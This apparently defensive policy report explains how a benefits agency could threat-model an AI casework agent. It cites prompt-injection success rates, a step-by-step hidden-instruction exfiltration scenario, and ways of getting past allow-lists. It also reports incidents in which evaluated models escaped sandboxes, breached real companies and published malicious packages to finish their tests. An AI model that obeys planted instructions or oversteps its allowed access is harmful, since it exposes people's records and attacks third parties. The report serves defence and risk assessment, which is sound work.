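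Most published success rates are for prompt injection. Two often-repeated figures, 11 percent and 81 percent, come from tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), first published in January 2025 as *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

The testers used AgentDojo, a free test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and then comes across data containing a planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. CAISI's agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to these attacks.

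The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks aimed at the same model, developing them on some of the office tasks and measuring them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The rise came from better attacks, so an agency that had tested the agent only against known attacks would have badly underestimated its exposure. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had written them for office tasks.

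CAISI also tested whether repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed, using five planted tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57 percent on a single try to 80 percent when testers tried each attack 25 times. If every try had an independent 57 percent chance, at least one success in 25 would be almost certain, so some of the tasks must have been much harder to trigger than others. An average can therefore fail to show the result that matters most to an agency, such as how often an attacker can get the agent to send out a large number of files.

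Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. A larger and more recent test is the public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no hint of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

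Attackers succeeded against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Participants could try an attack and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Of the 67,634 attacks submitted, 8,648 (about 13 percent) succeeded.

These rates don't show how often real attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues treat them as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Most real attackers would know less. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt over several turns. Successes kept accumulating at a steady rate, so participants had apparently not run out of ideas when the competition ended.

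For an agency choosing a model, how attacks transfer between models may be more useful to know than how often they succeed. NIST staff report in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks which beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. An attacker could therefore develop an attack without knowing which model an agency uses. Switching to a more resistant model would help, but the agency would have to retest it as attacks improved. Gray Swan has kept running the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on a model from the developer Reflection.

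Newer models have done better. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported from the same system card that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model controlled a web browser. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored 2.6 and 2.8 percent on the Gray Swan test. Results for the same model can vary between tests, though. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, lists weaker blocking of prompt injection among Mythos 5's safety regressions.

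How often attacks on a model succeed depends on the setting in which it runs. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, using extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. An agency would therefore need a rate for its own deployment, with its own tools and documents, because a vendor's overall score for the model is a weak substitute.

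Even a low rate can matter if attackers can keep trying. Suppose that each malicious upload to the benefits agency had a 0.5 percent chance of hijacking the casework agent, and that an attacker submitted 200 of them under different names. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, since a safeguard that stops an attack once may stop it every time. But a success rate on its own says little about risk without an estimate of how many attempts an attacker can make and what one success would expose.

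### Evidence on the other attacks

For most of the other categories, the evidence shows that attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. Some of this evidence comes from penetration tests, in which a company lets security specialists attack its systems. Eykholt and colleagues ran two such tests in 2025, and published them in 2026, to find out whether commercial agents, which go through stricter reviews than open-source ones, were safer. In both products, they ran their own code on the computers that hosted the agents.

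The second product let customers build their own chatbots and give them tools. The testers asked an agent to write and run a program that would give them remote control of the agent's host. The model identified that the program might be unsafe but still ran it. On the host, the testers found security certificates, details of internal services, and data from other sessions that the system should have erased. At a benefits agency, failing to erase session data could expose one applicant's files in another applicant's case.

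The bug-fixing assistant's developers had relied partly on human approval, reasoning that a user who tagged a bug report for the assistant consented to everything it then did. But the testers had hidden their instructions in formatting that the assistant could read and a person viewing the page couldn't see. The developers had also relied on their existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. Two tests are too few to show how common such flaws are, but nothing about these products suggests that they were unusual.

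The IBM team (2026) reviewed the February code of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. Its developers had added many safeguards, including isolated environments for running tools, but the main session still ran outside isolation by default, usually with all the privileges of the user's account. In theory, a malicious web page could make the agent rewrite its own settings and turn off its protections. MITRE (2026) also investigated OpenClaw in February and mapped its weaknesses to ATLAS, looking for techniques that attackers depend on and defenders could therefore block.

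In MINJA, a memory-poisoning experiment cited by Chu, an attacker who could send an agent only ordinary queries planted malicious entries in its memory 98.2 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the planted entries later caused harm. Among the 116 papers in Chu's survey, no benchmark tested attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant in a model until something triggers them. Chu classified the papers without a second reader to check the results, but a gap that complete is unlikely to be a classification error. An agency whose agent keeps a long-term memory currently has no standard test for the attacks that memory makes possible.

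### Harm with no attacker

In the largest documented cases of agents causing harm without an attacker, models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Developers had told the models to break into practice systems and had reduced or removed the usual safeguards. The cases became known in the summer of 2026.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI explained in August that its agents were supposed to have no internet access and, in most cases, no contact with each other. The agents found flaws in an internal software service and used the service to reach the internet and exchange messages. They then found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, exploited further flaws and ran code on dozens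 of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained some private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were looking for ways to pass their test, which included tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI staff had noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the messages and access were.

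OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The third model, an internal research version, stopped when it identified its target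 as real.

At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been misinformed. In September it added a fourth incident and changed its assessment, finding that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

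Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and a later search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. The rate seems low in large part because few of those runs would have put a model in the same position. When Anthropic recreated a test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent may overstate how often they would do so in reality.

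Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions there as well, so a wrong belief about the internet connection can't explain every case. Federal guidance on handling rogue agents followed in October.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to a benefits agency. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and its released products have safeguards that these tests left out. The casework agent also has far fewer tools. However, some of the conditions behind the OpenAI incident could arise in an office, where an agent might have a task it can't finish and access to a credential that would help. Developers would want to know beforehand what the casework agent would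 do if it couldn't find an applicant's income but came across a password for the payroll system. Nobody has published how often agents use the credential in such cases.

Someone else's agent could also intrude into an agency's systems. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organizations in its first report by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

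## What an agency would write in a threat model

A threat model applies the seven general attack categories to one deployment and sets out the targets, attackers, attack routes and likely harm. For the casework agent, the benefits agency would describe how one applicant's file could make the agent send out other applicants' records, and estimate how many records it could send.

The method below is voluntary, and the record format is a new proposal. But agencies already write several related documents, some of them compulsory.

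### How it differs from related documents

| Document | What it covers | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Threats of every kind to a system, with their likelihood and harm | The steps an attack on the agent would take |
| Privacy impact assessment | Why an agency collects personal information, and how it uses, shares and protects it | Ways an attacker could misuse the agent's tools |
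| Red-team report | The attacks that testers tried on one version, and the results | Routes the testers had no time or permission to try |
| System card | A developer's own tests of a model | The agency's tools, credentials and data |

A threat model overlaps most with the risk assessment. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) treats threat modelling that starts from particular data as "a form of risk assessment" covering both attack and defense. This approach suits an agency mainly worried about what an agent could leak. The guide is a voluntary draft, and as of January 2025 NIST still planned to finalize it.

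The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to do a privacy impact assessment when it buys or builds a system that handles identifiable information about the public. The assessment would establish whether the casework agent may read medical letters. In the threat model, the agency would assume that it may and examine what happens when someone interferes.

Red-team reports and system cards work best as evidence inside a threat model. If testers failed to hijack the agent last month, the agency should record that result, the version they tested and the attacks they used. A good score on a system card is weaker evidence, since it comes from a different setup from the agency's.

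### What federal controls already require

Three entries in SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue, come close to requiring threat modelling. RA-3, the risk assessment control, requires an agency to identify threats and vulnerabilities and to determine how likely and how serious the resulting harm would be. The agency must also consider harm to individuals from the processing of their personal information. It must document the results, review them at an interval it chooses, and update them after significant changes to the system or the environment it runs in.

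Under PL-2, the system security plan must define the system's components, the information they handle and their connections to other systems. It must also describe "any specific threats to the system that are of concern". The authorizing official or a representative must approve the plan before the agency puts it into effect. The plan can refer to other documents, so an agency could attach a threat model without rewriting the plan.

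SA-11(2) is the only one of the three that mentions threat modelling by name. Under it, the agency requires the developer to perform threat modelling during development and later testing. The agency fills in four blanks: the background information the developer must use, the tools and methods, the breadth and depth of the work, and the standard the evidence must meet. NIST's definition of a developer includes vendors, resellers and an agency's own programmers.

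Agencies must start from the control baselines in NIST's companion publication, SP 800-53B, which include a privacy baseline for systems that process personal information.

| Control | Low | Moderate | High | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-3, risk assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PL-2, security and privacy plans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RA-8, privacy impact assessment | No | No | No | Yes |
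| SA-11, developer testing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SA-11(2), developer threat modelling | No | No | No | No |

The control that names threat modelling is therefore optional for every federal system, including those whose failure would be catastrophic. NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 but did not change the baselines, according to its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* page.

Cloud vendors may face a stricter rule than agencies do. FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services, has its own control baselines. Two unofficial copies, Cloudaware's *SA-11(2) Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses (M)(H)* and ATO Pathways' *SA-11.2*, indicate that SA-11(2) is in the high baseline, and Cloudaware's also lists it as moderate. In a request for comment, FedRAMP proposed changes to several controls in the same family but not to this one. So the company that hosts the casework agent's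 model may have had to model threats to its service, while the agency that connected the service to two million records did not have to. The vendor's threat model can't replace one from the agency, because the vendor doesn't know what each customer will connect.

An overlay for agents could add the missing requirement by including SA-11(2) and specifying what the threat model must contain. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* page, an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in their blanks. NIST's agent overlays are still only proposed. In the meantime, an agency can add SA-11(2) to its own baseline and write it into the vendor's contract.

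The compulsory controls leave the agency much discretion. RA-3 requires it to identify threats but not to trace how an attack would move through the system. An agency could write "malicious input, likelihood moderate" and have an entry to show an assessor. A useful entry would also identify the input, who can write to it, and what the agent could do after reading it.

### Working through a deployment

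Many threat modellers organize their work around four questions, which a draft NIST example that uses genetic data words as "What are we working on?", "What could go wrong?", "What are we going to do about it?" and "Did we do a good job?" NIST staff answered the first with worksheets and diagrams of how the data moved, and the second with published lists of privacy threats. An agency could do the same for an AI agent, using the attack categories instead of the privacy lists.

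An agency would start with a diagram of the data flows. For the casework agent, an applicant's file goes from the upload page to storage, then through software that extracts its text, and then to the model. The model also receives the caseworker's request, the developer's standing instructions and the database results. A summary goes back to the caseworker, and emails go out to applicants. The diagram should follow the extracted text rather than the visible page, because the text may include words that a person would not see.

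The team then marks every input that an outsider can write to. Dehghantanha recommends treating uploaded documents, emails and web pages as hostile, unlike collections that the organization has vetted and controls access to. The agency's database falls between the two because staff control access to it, but applicants typed much of its contents, such as the remarks on their original forms. An instruction typed into a remarks box in 2024 could reach the agent in 2026 through a database that everyone regards as internal.

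The team then lists the agent's tools and credentials and writes down everything each one can do, however narrow its purpose. The casework agent's email tool, for example, accepts any address and any text. Agency staff may need to test what a tool can do themselves, since its documentation normally describes its intended use.

The team also has to name the possible adversaries. Dehghantanha lists five: an outsider who uses the system normally, someone who controls content the agent will read, an attacker who compromises a supplier, an insider, and an attacker who has taken over a connected service. For the casework agent, a dishonest applicant is in the second group, since applicants never talk to the agent directly. The team also needs to add the agent itself to the list, since it can do harm without any attacker.

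*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users limit what an agent may do, and found that six had no stated threat model. Of the other 15, ten treated the agent as well-meaning but fallible, six treated outside tools as possible adversaries, and one treated the agent's provider as a possible adversary. Some systems fell into more than one group. A product designed to trust all tools would give an agency little protection from a malicious one, so the agency would need to compare the designer's list of adversaries with its own.

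Some experts want threat models to also cover an AI system that attacks the computers it runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked this kind of threat modelling as the fifth most cost-effective priority in AI security. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI testing or monitoring. For an agent with two tools and no ability to run code, a short entry on this threat would probably be enough.

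To rate likelihood, the team can ask separately whether anyone would try the attack and whether it would work. Almost anyone can apply for benefits, and stolen identities are worth money, so attempts on the casework agent are likely. The team would need to test this particular deployment to judge whether they would work. For harm, the team can use the FIPS 199 scale, which the agency already applies to the whole system. If the team rates the harm from a leak as high but the system's confidentiality rating is moderate, one of the ratings is wrong. Raising the system's rating would subject it to the high baseline.

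Finally, the team decides what will reopen the threat model. RA-3 requires an update after "significant changes" but leaves the agency to interpret the term. For an agent, the triggers should include:

- a new model or model version
- a new tool, or a new function in an existing one
- a new source of documents or data
- wider permissions for any credential
- a change to the standing instructions
- an incident, or a newly published attack that would fit the deployment

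A one-sentence change to the standing instructions might need only a ten-minute check. The agency should also set a fixed review date, because attacks improve even when the agency changes nothing.

Writing a threat model requires people who know different parts of the deployment. A developer knows what the tools accept, and a security analyst knows how attackers work. A caseworker may be the only one who knows that applicants often upload files belonging to relatives, or that nobody reads the agent's outgoing emails.

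### The exposure record

The results need a standard form so that an authorizing official can compare deployments. One option is an exposure record for each of the seven attack categories, with the following fields.

| Field | What the agency enters |
|---|---|
| Status | "Applicable", or "not applicable, because" and a reason someone can check |
| Adversary and route | Who could start the attack, and each step from the way in to the harm |
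| Reach | The records, tools and systems exposed if the attack works |
| Likelihood and harm | A rating for each, with the reasoning |
| Controls | Each safeguard, and the step of the route it blocks |
| Evidence | Tests, settings and vendor documents, with dates and version numbers |
| Residual risk | What remains, and the official who accepted it |
| Owner and dates | A named person, the date of the entry, the next review and the triggers |

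The "not applicable" entries need as much care as the others, since they are the easiest way to avoid work. Each should give a reason that an assessor can check, such as "the agent keeps no notes between cases," rather than "the vendor is reputable." Staff could support the claim about notes by citing the relevant setting and testing whether traces of one case appear in the next. They should also write down what would make the claim false, such as the vendor turning on a memory feature.

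The shortened entries below cover six of the categories. The fictional benefits agency might have written them on December 1, 2026, with a review due by June 1, 2027. Job titles stand in for people's names.

| Category | Status and reason | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Applicable: the email tool accepts any address | A test message reached an outside mailbox | Case-system manager |
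| Stolen or excessive privilege | Applicable: the service account can read two million records | List of the account's permissions | Identity manager |
| Poisoned memory or data | Applicable: no memory between cases, but applicants wrote some of the database text | Two-case test; list of free-text fields | Database manager |
| Compromised suppliers | Applicable: a vendor could change the model or the text-extraction software | Contract terms; list of components | Contract manager |
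| Spread between agents | Not applicable, because no other agent can send this one input or read its output | List of connections; network settings | Network manager |
| No attacker | Applicable: the agent could email the wrong person when two applicants share a name | Trial with duplicate names | Head of casework |

The entry on spread between agents would become false if another office started using an agent to read the case summaries. That office might not think to tell anyone, so the network manager would need to check periodically.

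### A file with hidden instructions

The seventh category, prompt injection, needs a longer entry because it is the most likely way for an outsider to take control of the casework agent. The central scenario has six steps:

1. An attacker applies for benefits and uploads a bank statement. It contains a paragraph in white type, worded as an order from the agency's fraud office to collect other applicants' records and email them to a given address for checking.
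2. The upload page scans the file for viruses and finds none, because the file contains only text.
3. A caseworker opens the case. The software extracts all the text, including the white type, and passes it to the model.
4. The model follows the order and queries the database for other applicants. The database returns their records, since the service account has permission to read them.
5. The model calls the email tool with the records and the attacker's address, and the mail server sends the message.
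6. The agent writes an ordinary summary of the bank statement, and the caseworker notices nothing wrong.

Dehghantanha suggests drawing such a sequence as a graph, with the attacker's technique and any necessary condition marked on each link. This attack depends on four conditions: the software keeps hidden text, the model follows the instruction, the account can read other people's records, and the email tool accepts an unknown address. Removing any one of them would stop this version of the attack. The agency can change three of them itself, but it has the least control over whether the model follows the instruction, which is what a vendor's test scores measure.

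#### How many records are within reach

The service account can open two million records, but one hijacked run could not send them all. Suppose the database tool returns at most 50 records per query and the surrounding program ends any run after 50 tool calls. If the agent used 40 calls for queries and 10 for emails, it could send out 40 × 50 = 2,000 people's records before the program ended the run.

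The agency could narrow the account's access to the caseworker's own cases, or to the one case that is open. If a caseworker has 400 cases, with an average of 2.5 people in each, the figures would be:

| What the agent can read | People's records it can open | Most it could send in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |
| The caseworker's 400 cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The open case | 2.5 on average | 2.5 on average |

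Limiting the agent to the caseworker's cases cuts the number of records it can open by a factor of 2,000, but only halves the possible loss from a single run. An agency that reported only the cut in records would make the change look far more effective against a one-off attack than it is. Limiting the agent to the open case reduces both the number of records and the possible loss to almost nothing. It should also be practical, because the caseworker chooses the case before the agent starts.

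To compare the options over many attacks, the team can multiply three numbers:

expected records exposed = attempts × success rate × records per success

Suppose 3 of 600 test files hijacked the agent, a success rate of 0.5 percent, and an attacker uploads 200 files. If the agent can access every case, each hijack exposes 2,000 records, and the expected loss is 200 × 0.005 × 2,000 = 2,000 records. If the agent can access only the open case, each hijack exposes an average of 1.5 people other than the applicant, and the expected loss is 200 × 0.005 × 1.5 = 1.5 records. The second estimate is probably too high, because an attacker who invents 200 applicants creates cases with no real people in them.

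These averages are rough. If the agent can read every case, the agency might lose no records or several thousand. Three successes in 600 tests is also a small sample, so the true rate for those attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.5 percent, and better attacks could succeed much more often. But if the agent can read only the open case, the estimate would stay low even if every attack worked. In that case, 200 successes would expose about 300 people, compared with up to 400,000 if the agent could read every case.

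Disclosing a few records can still cause serious harm. For example, a case might involve a former partner who has moved to a secret address to hide from the applicant. The agency would therefore lower its harm rating only from high to moderate.

The completed entry might look like this, before the agency makes any changes:

| Field | Entry for prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Status | Applicable |
| Adversary and route | Any applicant; uploaded file to model, then database, then email |
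| Reach | 2,000,000 records in total; up to 2,000 per run |
| Likelihood and harm | Likelihood moderate: attempts are easy but few test files worked. Harm high: bank and medical details of thousands of people |
| Controls | Virus scan (does not block any step); limit of 50 tool calls (caps the loss at step 5) |
| Evidence | 3 of 600 test files succeeded on November 20, 2026, with the current model version |
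| Residual risk | Not accepted; the official requires narrower access before launch |
| Owner and dates | Case-system manager; written December 1, 2026; review by June 1, 2027, or after any trigger |

As a result of the exercise, the official holds back the launch. The agency would then choose its safeguards, repeat the tests and write a new entry. Hidden text could also make the agent leave a damaging fact out of a summary. The agency would need a separate entry for that harm, which narrower access to the database would not prevent.

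### What a threat model can't settle

A threat model covers attacks that somebody has already thought of, but attackers can write new ones, as CAISI's testers did. Part of the analysis can still apply to new attacks if operators assume, as Dehghantanha advises, that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The number of exposed records then depends much more on the agent's access and tools, which the agency can list, than on the exact wording of the attack. The approach still fails if the attacker finds a route missing from the diagram.

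The evidence also goes out of date. The result of 3 in 600 applies to one model version with one set of instructions. Vendors sometimes change a model or the filters around it without changing its name, so an agency might not know that its test results no longer apply. The agency could rerun a small set of test files every week and reopen the threat model if the results changed. This would catch large changes in behavior but could easily miss a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent.

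Only the vendor knows some facts, such as what data it used to train the model, how its filters work and which of its staff can see customers' files. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic but could not inspect how the products represented users' permissions internally, because all five were closed-source. NIST describes the general problem in its catalogue's definition of a "commodity service", one that a provider sells to a large and varied set of customers. The buyer has limited insight into how the provider operates and typically can't require specific controls.

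A large department may be able to negotiate for more information, using contract language from SA-11(2). A small agency that buys a standard product may have to write "unknown" in the record and base its ratings on the worst plausible answer. That could make the vendor look riskier than it is, but would also give the vendor a reason to supply the facts.

It is also unclear how long a threat model should be. One NIST draft lists 13 authors and takes about 50 pages to demonstrate the method. Shostack + Friends Blog, commenting on the draft, asked whether NIST was setting the bar too high. Few agencies could do that much work for every agent, and a very long document is more likely to go unread. For the casework agent, one diagram and seven records would probably fit on ten pages.

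Outsiders will rarely be able to judge how good an agency's threat model is, because an attacker could use a good one to plan an attack. PL-2 requires agencies to protect their security plans from unauthorized disclosure, and the same would apply to a threat model attached to one. Inspectors general and GAO could review it in private. The public might learn only that the threat model exists, when the agency last updated it and how many of its entries are marked "not applicable".

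## Compensating controls and what they must show

The benefits agency's authorizing official would not accept the risk of prompt injection until staff narrowed the casework agent's access. Staff must now choose safeguards and show that these safeguards protect applicants' records well enough. A safeguard that replaces one in the control baseline is a compensating control, and NIST sets conditions for using it.

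### When an agency can use one

NIST's glossary defines *compensating controls* as security and privacy controls "employed in lieu of the controls in the baselines" of SP 800-53B "that provide equivalent or comparable protection for a system or organization."

The conditions come from SP 800-53B itself, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*. An agency can use a compensating control when it has no choice but to drop a baseline control and still needs the protection. Usually the baseline control is technically infeasible, costs too much for what it achieves, or gets in the way of the agency's work. The agency then has to:

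- look for a replacement in the SP 800-53 catalogue, and go elsewhere only if nothing there is suitable
- explain why it couldn't implement the baseline control and how the replacement meets the requirement
- assess and accept the risk of using the replacement

Several controls may be needed to replace one. In NIST's example, an organization too small to divide sensitive duties among several people might instead use more frequent audits, extra training or stricter background checks. NIST says compensating controls are not a way to avoid complying. Agencies can't drop controls that implement a law or policy, and OMB can forbid agencies to alter particular controls.

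These conditions are formally guidelines. But agencies have to start from the baselines, so an agency that ignored the conditions would struggle to defend its choice of controls.

Suppose the benefits agency's case database is 20 years old and can give an account access to either every record or none. The moderate baseline includes AC-6, least privilege, under which each account should have only the access it needs. The agency can't do this inside the database, so it puts a small program in front that rejects any query about a case other than the open one. This query checker is a compensating control. The table compares it with four other options.

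| Option | What the agency does | Example for the casework agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating control | Replaces a baseline control that it can't implement | Puts the query checker in front of the database |
| Tailored control | Keeps a baseline control and adapts it to the system | Decides how often staff review the agent's permissions |
| Overlay | Applies adjustments published for a whole class of systems | Uses NIST's overlay for single agents, once it exists |
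| Plan of action | Leaves a weakness in place and sets a date for fixing it | Plans to replace the database by late 2027 |
| Risk acceptance | Leaves a weakness in place with an official's signature | Lets the agent read every case |

NIST treats choosing compensating controls as one step in tailoring, so the first two rows formally overlap. Unlike the other options, a plan of action and a signature do not protect anyone's records in the meantime. An agency can combine options, such as by using the query checker until the new database is in place.

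### What "comparable" can mean for prompt injection

An assessor can compare the query checker with the control it replaces. Defenses against prompt injection are harder to assess, because NIST wrote none of the baseline controls for that attack. An agency that adds a filter for hidden text is supplementing its baseline rather than replacing a control in it. NIST expects agencies to do this when their risk assessments show a need, but the security plan has no blank entry that would prompt an assessor to ask about it.

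The baselines' assumptions also fit agents badly. NIST did not design them to cover insider threats or systems that communicate across security domains, and it advises that agencies facing either will probably need more controls. A hijacked agent behaves much like a dishonest employee, and Eykholt and colleagues, who ran IBM's attacks on two commercial agents, call it a "controllable insider threat".

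One new proposal would be to compare outcomes. No baseline control mentions prompt injection, but AC-4 (information flow enforcement) addresses the harm in the hidden-instruction scenario. AC-4 is in the moderate and high baselines and requires a system to enforce the agency's rules about where information may go. The benefits agency never approved sending one applicant's records to another, so its safeguards would give comparable protection if they prevented this even when the model followed the attacker's instruction.

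NIST already encourages agencies to consider controls in groups. It calls what a group achieves together a "capability" and notes that one control can fail without the capability failing. Officials should decide whether to authorize a system based on how well it achieves the capabilities the agency needs.

The assumption that the model will obey the attacker is strict, but Podala Narasimha (2026) supports it in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, arguing that every control should hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent. The paper concerns agents that manage software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, and reports no measured results. Its reasoning applies equally well to a casework agent. A standing instruction that forbids the agent to email records would fail this test.

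For some harms, controls can't pass the test. For example, if hidden text makes the agent leave a damaging fact out of a summary, no program outside the model can reliably detect the omission. The agency could have caseworkers read the original documents, but it would still have to openly accept the remaining risk.

### How the main controls work

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), guidance on rogue agents from NIST, NSA and CISA, starts with technical controls. It is voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents, though it suggests that it may also apply to those that deploy them.

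An agent should have its own identity. If it shares an account with other programs or borrows an employee's login, the agency can't limit or cancel its access without affecting the account's other users. Podala Narasimha also recommends short-lived credentials that name both the agent and the person it is working for. The database would then allow only what both are permitted to do, so a caseworker couldn't use the agent to open a colleague's restricted file. But a separate identity wouldn't stop the hidden-instruction attack, because the agent would still have permission to run the queries.

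NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. In a non-binding January draft about predictive AI, NIST (2026) extends least privilege to "non-human identities", including AI agents. It suggests giving each automated service its own identity and restricting service accounts to specific datasets. In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, also non-binding, for a project on applying existing identity and authorization standards to agents.

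Least privilege works best when permissions are set for each task. The casework agent could receive a credential for a single case when a caseworker opens that case, and lose it when the run ends. Permissions based on the agent's whole job would be much broader, because over a year it might work on any case in the country.

A separate program can also check every tool call before it runs, including the contents of the call as well as the name of the tool. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a rule that lets an agent change how many copies of a program are running but never reduce the number to zero. The checks have to cover every route, since an agent that could log in to the database directly would bypass them.

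Simple lists of approved commands are not enough. IBM's testers found that the bug-fixing assistant skipped its list of banned commands whenever a command matched its approved list, so they could attach a banned command to an approved one. Attackers can also adapt to a second AI model used as the checker. Michael and Roesner found that 12 of the 21 permission systems they reviewed instead relied on ordinary code or on the user's own decision.

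The usual way to block outbound traffic is to allow network connections only to a short list of addresses, such as the model vendor's. Both products that IBM's team attacked lacked effective limits of this kind, and the testers could connect from the agent's host to an outside computer. But such limits alone would not stop data from leaving in the casework agent's emails, because these go through the agency's own mail server, which has to stay open.

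Restricting the agent to the applicant's address on file would not help either, because in the hidden-instruction scenario the attacker is the applicant. The hidden paragraph could tell the agent to send the records to whoever uploaded the file. The agency would therefore have to control the contents of each email. The email tool could accept only a case number and ticks on a list of missing documents, and ordinary code would fill in the address and the wording. An attacker could in theory use the ticks as a code, but 12 boxes could carry little more than a three-digit number.

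Data can also leak through the caseworker's screen. If the screen loads images from web addresses that the agent writes, the agent could put part of a record into an address, and the browser would send it to the attacker's server. Showing summaries as plain text, with no links or images, would prevent this.

Human approval helps when the reviewer sees exactly what will happen, including the full text of any email, and has time to read it. According to Michael and Roesner, people who face too many requests tend to grant too much. In their tests, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed approval for every action that a permission setting covered, and they found no way to approve any in advance. Claude and Codex could review actions automatically, but users could see and control little of how that worked. The benefits agency would do better to save approvals for rare and consequential requests, such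 as opening a second case.

An input filter works before the model reads the file. It might scan for phrases that look like orders, or turn each page into a picture and extract only the words a person could see. The second method would exclude white type on a white page, but not an instruction in ordinary black type on page 14 of a bank statement.

Reversible actions limit the damage from mistakes as well as attacks. Podala Narasimha recommends sending changes through a queue that allows review, keeps a history and lets staff undo them. This would be very useful for an agent that edited case records, but less so for the casework agent, because nobody can recall an email after it arrives. A 15-minute delay before sending would give staff a chance to stop one. Logs and the power to shut an agent down also help mainly after an attack has begun.

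The table matches these safeguards to the nearest controls in NIST's catalogue. A "yes" means only that the general control is in the moderate baseline. An agency could satisfy the control without doing anything specific to agents.

| Safeguard | Nearest catalogue control | In the moderate baseline? | Effect on the hidden-instruction attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | AC-2, account management | Yes | None alone |
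| Access to the open case only | AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Exposes 2.5 people's records on average |
| Checks on tool calls | AC-3, access enforcement | Yes | Reject queries about other cases |
| Form-letter emails only | SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | No | Keep records out of emails |
| Human approval | AC-4(9), human reviews | No | May catch the email |
| Input filter | SI-10, information input validation | Yes | May catch the file |
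| Reversible actions | CP-10(2), transaction recovery | Yes | Little |

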